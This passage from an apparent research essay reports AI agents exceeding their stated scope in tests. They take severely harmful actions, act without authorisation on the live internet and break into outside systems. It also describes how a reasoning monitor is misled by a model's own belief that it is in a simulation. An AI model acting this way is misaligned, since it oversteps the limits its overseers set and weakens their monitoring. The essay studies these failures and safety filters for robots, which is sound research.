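A later test gives the best reason to doubt that a written scope would have been enough. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside a stated scope, so the right response was to fail, as Microsoft's draft would require. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so the 30% may overstate what they would do on the real internet. The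 agents in *ScopeBench* also broke written limits when nothing else would reach the goal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had given it internet access on purpose, so a false statement that there was no internet can't explain those actions.

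The fault therefore seems to differ between models. A missing rule explains much of the problem with Opus 4.7, because clues about authorisation changed its behaviour. Mythos 5 misread the evidence, and even when added signs led it to say that its surroundings might be real, it went ahead about as often as before. A better description of when to be careful would not have helped much with this second problem.

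OpenAI's rule requires a model to take care with side effects whether or not it believes its surroundings are real. Describing the task as a simulation, as Anthropic's prompts did, does not by itself suspend the rule. If Mythos 5 had followed such a rule, its theory about the simulation would have been irrelevant to the upload. This is better than a rule that covers only real systems, which would give a model trying to finish its task an incentive to conclude that nothing is real. A model could still look for another reason why the rule doesn't apply.

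A rule's position in the transcript also affects whether a model follows it. Anthropic inserted a reminder into the Mythos 5 transcript, near the model's harmful actions, that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% when it had taken one turn since, 45% after two turns and 40% after three. It never stopped without the reminder. The other two models Anthropic studied in depth showed the same pattern. These runs lasted many hours, so a scope stated only at the beginning would have been hundreds of turns old by the time it mattered. A rule learned in training might not lose its effect in the same way, but the result is a good reason to repeat limits just before risky actions.

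A second system that checks a model can fail for the same reason the model does. One of Anthropic's new monitors reads a model's reasoning after a run to detect sabotage and extreme recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude, as the model had, that the environment was simulated. Other monitors, which block actions during a run, reliably caught such behaviour when Anthropic tested them.

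A model that decides to stop also needs a way to do so. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, couldn't, and then broke into outside systems. Anthropic has examined this incident less closely than the others, so it isn't clear how much the missing exit contributed. But "fail the task" and "stop if unsure" work only if the software around the model lets it fail or stop, and the people who write the policy may not build that software.

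## Combining affordance prediction with caution: a worked example

Mythos 5 often went ahead with its upload even after saying that its surroundings might be real, so a rule that relies on the agent's own judgement can fail. Developers can instead put part of the rule in a safety filter, separate software that checks each action before the agent carries it out. Some recent filters combine affordance prediction with default caution. A learned model predicts what an action will do, an uncertainty estimate indicates how far to trust the prediction, and the filter overrides any action whose predicted outcome is harmful or too uncertain.

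### A filter that treats the unpredictable as a failure

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built such a filter for a robot arm with cameras. It has four parts:

1. A world model compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it.
2. A classifier, trained on recordings with failures labelled, gives each latent state a score m, which is negative if the state is a failure.
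3. Five small networks also predict the next latent state. The more they disagree, the higher the uncertainty u.
4. A fallback policy, which learns inside the world model, picks the action that keeps the robot furthest from failure.

The filter combines the score and the uncertainty into a safety margin:

margin = min(m, κ(c − u))

Here c is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the state is a known failure or if u is above c, so the filter treats a future that it can't predict as if it were a failure. It then looks ahead. Leaving out a discount factor, the safety value of a state z is

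V(z) = min(margin(z), max V(z′))

where the maximum is over the actions available in z, and z′ is the state each one leads to. Because the formula takes a minimum instead of a sum, later successes can't make up for a disaster. Suppose a tower of blocks is still standing, with a margin of 0.6, but even the best next action leads to a value of −0.4. V is then −0.4, which means that the tower will fall whatever the robot does.

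The filter allows an action if it leads to a state with a high enough value. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over, and if the fallback action is too uncertain, the robot can halt and ask for help.

The uncertainty u is meant to reflect missing knowledge, not chance. If all five networks give a nudged block a 50% chance of falling left and a 50% chance of falling right, their predictions match, so u is zero. If three give it a nearly 100% chance of falling left and the other two give it a nearly 100% chance of falling right, u is high.

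Seo and colleagues set c using recordings they had kept out of training. For the robot arm, they chose c so that at least 90% of similar recordings would stay below it for at least 90% of their steps. This limits false alarms in familiar conditions but doesn't guarantee how many dangers the filter will catch.

### Jenga with a robot arm

In the main test, a game of Jenga, the arm had to pull a block out of a tower and put it on top. The models learned from 720 recordings: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements that didn't touch the tower. The researchers then replayed 50 action sequences that had each made the tower collapse. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with the full filter and in 82% with a version that predicted failures but ignored uncertainty, even though that version had a stricter threshold. The full filter overrode 19% of actions and the other version 8%.

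The replayed actions didn't adapt to the filter's corrections, so this test shows whether the tower stayed standing, not whether the robot could still complete its task. The researchers measured both in a simulated task, where the arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. They tried the filters with two task policies.

| Task policy | Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
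|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | Predicted failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | Failures and uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Imitation | None | 52% | 44% | 4% |
| Imitation | Predicted failures only | 42% | 51% | 7% |
| Imitation | Failures and uncertainty | 57% | 15% | 28% |

With the imitation policy, the filter that ignored uncertainty was worse than no filter. Seo and colleagues found that this filter overestimates the safety of unfamiliar actions, so its corrections can be dangerous. The filter that accounted for uncertainty reduced failures to 15%, but more than a quarter of its runs ended without a result.

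The filter can also avoid hazards that are missing from its training data. In one test, a simulated car learned from 1,000 recordings that never entered the forbidden areas. The filter still distinguished safe states from unsafe ones with 94% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds, because the forbidden areas were also the unfamiliar ones. In another test, the car could safely drive off the edge of the map, where it had no data, so the researchers had to exempt that area by hand. A household robot would meet harmless but unfamiliar situations all the time and might need many such exemptions.

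*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that measures its own prediction errors while the robot works. The filter uses these errors to set a range of possible states, and it evaluates each action by the least safe state in that range. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot safety, calls filters based on latent states indispensable in practice, even without strict guarantees. Seo and colleagues also acknowledge that a world model can be wrong in familiar situations, where uncertainty is too low to trigger the filter.

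### The vase in numbers

Prediction and caution can lead to different choices, as a small calculation with illustrative figures shows. The wiping robot has four plans for a table with a vase on it. Each breakage carries a 10-point penalty. The "highest plausible chance" is the most pessimistic estimate consistent with the robot's experience.

| Plan | Task reward | Chance of breakage | Expected score | Highest plausible chance | Worst-case score |
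|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe straight through | 10 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Move the vase first | 9 | 0.05 | 8.5 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Wipe around it | 7 | 0.01 | 6.9 | 0.05 | 6.5 |
| Stop and ask | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If the robot considers only task reward, it wipes straight through. Suppose instead it uses an affordance set whose intents include leaving other objects intact, with a tolerance ε of 0.1. If breakage is the only thing that can go wrong, the mismatch between intent and outcome equals the chance of breakage. For wiping straight through, that chance exceeds ε, so the set excludes this plan and the robot picks the best remaining one, moving the vase. Choosing by expected score gives the same result.

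The worst-case score favours wiping around the vase, which doesn't depend on an untested grip. The robot may have moved many cups but never a vase like this one, so its estimate of 0.05 could be badly wrong. Applying the tolerance of 0.1 to the highest plausible chances gives the same result, because it rules out moving the vase.

The robot's choice also depends on the penalty for a breakage. With expected scores, the robot moves the vase if the penalty is between about 1.3 and 50 points, wipes around it between 50 and 200, and asks above 200. With worst-case scores, it starts asking at 40. An affordance set doesn't account for this penalty unless someone sets a stricter tolerance for valuable objects.

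This caution can fade as the robot learns. If it practises with similar vases and the highest plausible chance of harm from moving one drops below 0.25, moving the vase has the best worst-case score again. Until then, the robot loses two points of task reward each time because it doesn't know enough about the risk.

### Medicine in place of the vase

Suppose the object is a plastic pill box instead of a vase, and someone has left it by their chair as a reminder to take their evening dose. The robot moves the box to a shelf, wipes the table and leaves the box on the shelf. This plan scores 9 on both measures because a sturdy box won't break even in the worst case. It also satisfies an intent to leave other objects intact. A penalty for lost options is close to zero because the robot can easily put the box back, and the robot isn't uncertain because it has moved hundreds of small boxes. The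 plan passes every check, but the owner may miss a dose because the box is no longer by the chair.

People use the position of medicines as a reminder. All 20 people interviewed at home for *Toward the Design of Sensing-Based Medication Adherence Aids* explained in detail where they kept their medicines and why. One kept hers on the nightstand next to her glasses. In *Exploring medicines management by COPD patients and their social networks*, a patient described leaving the next dose in view to notice if they had forgotten it. Moving a box could plausibly lead to a missed dose, though these interviews don't show how often it does.

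In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) call this kind of harm an epistemic side effect, a change to what people know or believe that the task didn't require. They point out that relative reachability accounts for only the agent's own abilities, which is why it would also miss the vase on the high shelf.

Their alternative gives the robot extra reward, when it finishes, in proportion to

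E[V(h, s)]

where s is the real state of the room and h is what the person has observed. V is how well the person will do from there. The two have to be separate because people act on what they have seen, while the results depend on where things really are.

In a simulated kitchen, the robot took utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another to cook a meal. Without the extra reward, it put everything into one cupboard because that was quicker. A person looking for the dishes then lost seven points, or never found them if they checked only one cupboard. With the extra reward, the robot returned each item to its original place, although this lost it four points. It also avoided knocking over a "wet floor" sign that was in its way, although the sign was not part of its task.

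A rule to put everything back would protect the pill box just as well, unless its owner came looking for it during the wiping. But it would also return a knife to the edge of a worktop. Klassen and colleagues' robot can distinguish these cases in principle, but the researchers had to write the person's possible plans by hand. A pretrained model could probably suggest many such plans if asked how moving an object would affect people.

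### The list inside each method

None of these methods needs a list of situations, but each depends on a list of something else.

| Method | What someone has to supply | What would protect the medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Affordance set | Intents | "People can still find what they left out" |
| Failure filter | Failed states, or labelled examples | Examples of people unable to find something |
| Penalty for lost options | Auxiliary goals | The owner's goal of taking the dose on time |
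| Asking in unfamiliar situations | Features that define similarity | Whether someone placed the object there on purpose |

Some of these lists are explicit, such as the set of predefined intents that Khetarpal and colleagues give their 2026 system as an input. Even with random auxiliary goals, someone has to decide which goals the robot can represent. In large environments, the penalty for lost options also needs someone to define how similar two states are. A robot can rarely restore a room exactly, so Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving it credit for being able to reach states close to the original.

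The list of features is the easiest to overlook, because it depends on the sensors and on what the robot learns to notice. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes a filter that must make a robot lift a pan off a hotplate before the wax inside overheats. Across 20 trials, the robot always lifted the pan in time when the filter had an infrared camera, but failed 85% of the time when it had only an ordinary camera. Someone had to realise that heat mattered and choose a sensor that could detect it.

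A robot can have a suitable sensor and still discard the information it needs. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a simulated ball in a maze that contained a block. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The world model received pictures of the block but had learned to ignore it, and a filter that used the model's latent state could not tell the two scenes apart in any of the pairs. Adding collision labels to the world model's training raised the share of pairs the filter could tell apart to 10%. A separate network trained only on the collision labels reached 86%.

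The choice of features also affects how often a filter refuses safe actions. Mootz and colleagues set every filter to miss about 2% of hazards. The filter that used the world model's latent state refused 30% of safe actions, and the ball reached 39% of its reachable goals. The filter with the separate network refused 16%, and the ball reached 72% of those goals, the same as without a filter. This is only one simple maze, but it suggests that a robot needs to learn features for safety separately from those for its task. The separate network also depended on a list, since people had decided that touching a wall or the block counted as harm.

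### Whether these lists are shorter

Suppose a home has 200 kinds of object and a robot does 30 tasks there. A list of situations might need an entry for each combination of object and task, or 6,000 entries. A list of harmful effects, such as breaking, spilling, burning and going missing, might need a dozen entries, plus a few facts about each kind of object. A new task would add 200 entries to the first list and perhaps none to the second.

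*SafeLoop* (Lou, Zhang et al., 2026) provides some evidence that a short list of hazards can work across many tasks. The system predicts hazards to the robot's body, including collisions and getting stuck, and hazards to objects, including drops, topples and disturbing something that isn't part of the task. That last hazard could cover a vase, a laptop or a hearing aid without naming any of them. When the system predicts a hazard, it moves the arm back to an earlier safe position and lets the robot try again. Across 24 simulated tasks, this reduced hazard rates by 56% to 75%, depending on the robot policy, and hardly affected task success.

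Lou and colleagues say that new kinds of hazard need new labelled examples, but that the part of the system that decides when to back up can stay the same. Backing up moves only the arm, so it can't repair a vase that has already fallen.

People could also add to the list while the robot is in use. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user show the filter a picture of a state to avoid, without retraining the filter. For example, the owner of a vase could supply a picture of it lying on the floor. It would be much harder to supply a picture of some other harms, such as a missed dose.

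A drawback of general lists is that forgetting one kind of effect makes the robot careless about it in every task, while forgetting an entry in a list of situations leaves only that situation unprotected. Until someone adds "going missing", for example, the robot might move pills, keys and glasses all over the house. But adding it once helps with all of them, so the mistake is also easier to fix.

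Lists of effects seem shorter and more reusable for physical damage, because objects break, spill and burn in much the same ways whatever the robot's task. The case is weaker for harms that depend on people. "Going missing" is a single entry, but to apply it the robot has to know who will look for the pill box, when and where.

### Measuring similarity by what actions would do

A developer could have the robot treat two states as alike when the same actions would have the same effects in both, instead of choosing features by hand. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (2021) explains that an agent can't apply anything it has learned to a new state if it treats every state as unique, but makes many mistakes if it treats all states as alike, because it then applies everything it has learned everywhere. Grouping states by what happens in them over the long run is a compromise.

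The best-known distance of this kind is the bisimulation metric, which can be written as

d(s₁, s₂) = c_R |r(s₁) − r(s₂)| + c_T W(s₁, s₂)

The first term compares the rewards in the two states. W measures how far apart the next states are likely to be, using the same distance d, and c_R and c_T are weights. This metric is unsuitable for the vase problem because it depends on the task reward. That reward is the same whether the vase is upright or broken, so the distance between the two states is zero. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the extreme case where the reward is zero everywhere, all the distances are zero too.

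Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, remove the reward. Their distance is

d(s₁, s₂) = (1 − c) ‖ψ(s₁) − ψ(s₂)‖ + c × (average of W over all actions)

where ψ(s) keeps only the features of a state that help to work out which action the agent has just taken. W now compares the next states after the same action in both. The distance can take account of a wall several steps away, because it affects what later movements will do, while ignoring a flickering background that the agent can't influence. The upright and broken vases would now be some distance apart, since the robot can lift only one of them in one piece.

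Averaging over actions is a weakness for safety. If a glass vase and an acrylic one behave differently under only one action in 100, that difference adds very little to the distance between them. It would be safer to use the largest difference over all actions, as the reward-based metric that Rudolph and colleagues start from does.

*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) instead describes a state by how many steps it takes to get there from every other state. In theory, a vase has the same description in evening light as at noon, because the light doesn't change how to reach that state. An intact vase and a broken one have very different descriptions, because a broken vase can't become intact again. The researchers used these descriptions to help robots reach goals, not to make them safer.

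But nobody can compute the distances from every state. According to *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), practical versions use a limited number of landmark states from the training data. Suppose there are three landmarks, all with the vase intact. From these, the robot might need 4, 6 and 9 steps to reach a room with an intact vase, and 5, 7 and 10 to reach the same room with a broken one, so the distances barely distinguish the two outcomes. Adding a single landmark with a broken vase would reveal that the damage is permanent. The method therefore depends on another implicit list of situations, the ones chosen as landmarks.

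Andries, Chavez-Garcia and colleagues (2018), in *Affordance Equivalences in Robotics*, call two affordances equivalent if they produce equivalent effects, as when a robot can clean a whiteboard with either a wiper or an eraser. To judge whether two actions have "the same effects", the robot needs a set of effect detectors, such as one for how far an object has moved, and a function that decides when two readings are close enough. As with the effect categories that Şahin and colleagues set by hand, the robot can't notice a difference that its detectors don't measure, such as a scratch on the board.

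Grouping states by what actions would do still seems better than grouping them by appearance, at least for physical harm, but it matters whose actions count. The robot can do much the same things with the pill box on the shelf as by the chair, but an owner who doesn't know where it is can't take the pills on time. Andries and colleagues include the actor in each affordance, so their notation could record this difference, provided that the robot also had a model of what the owner knows. Such a model might also distinguish the two photographs, because the owner can still look at the picture after the robot throws away the spare print, but nobody can look at the other photograph once it is gone. This approach would still treat reading a private letter as harmless, as an impact penalty does.
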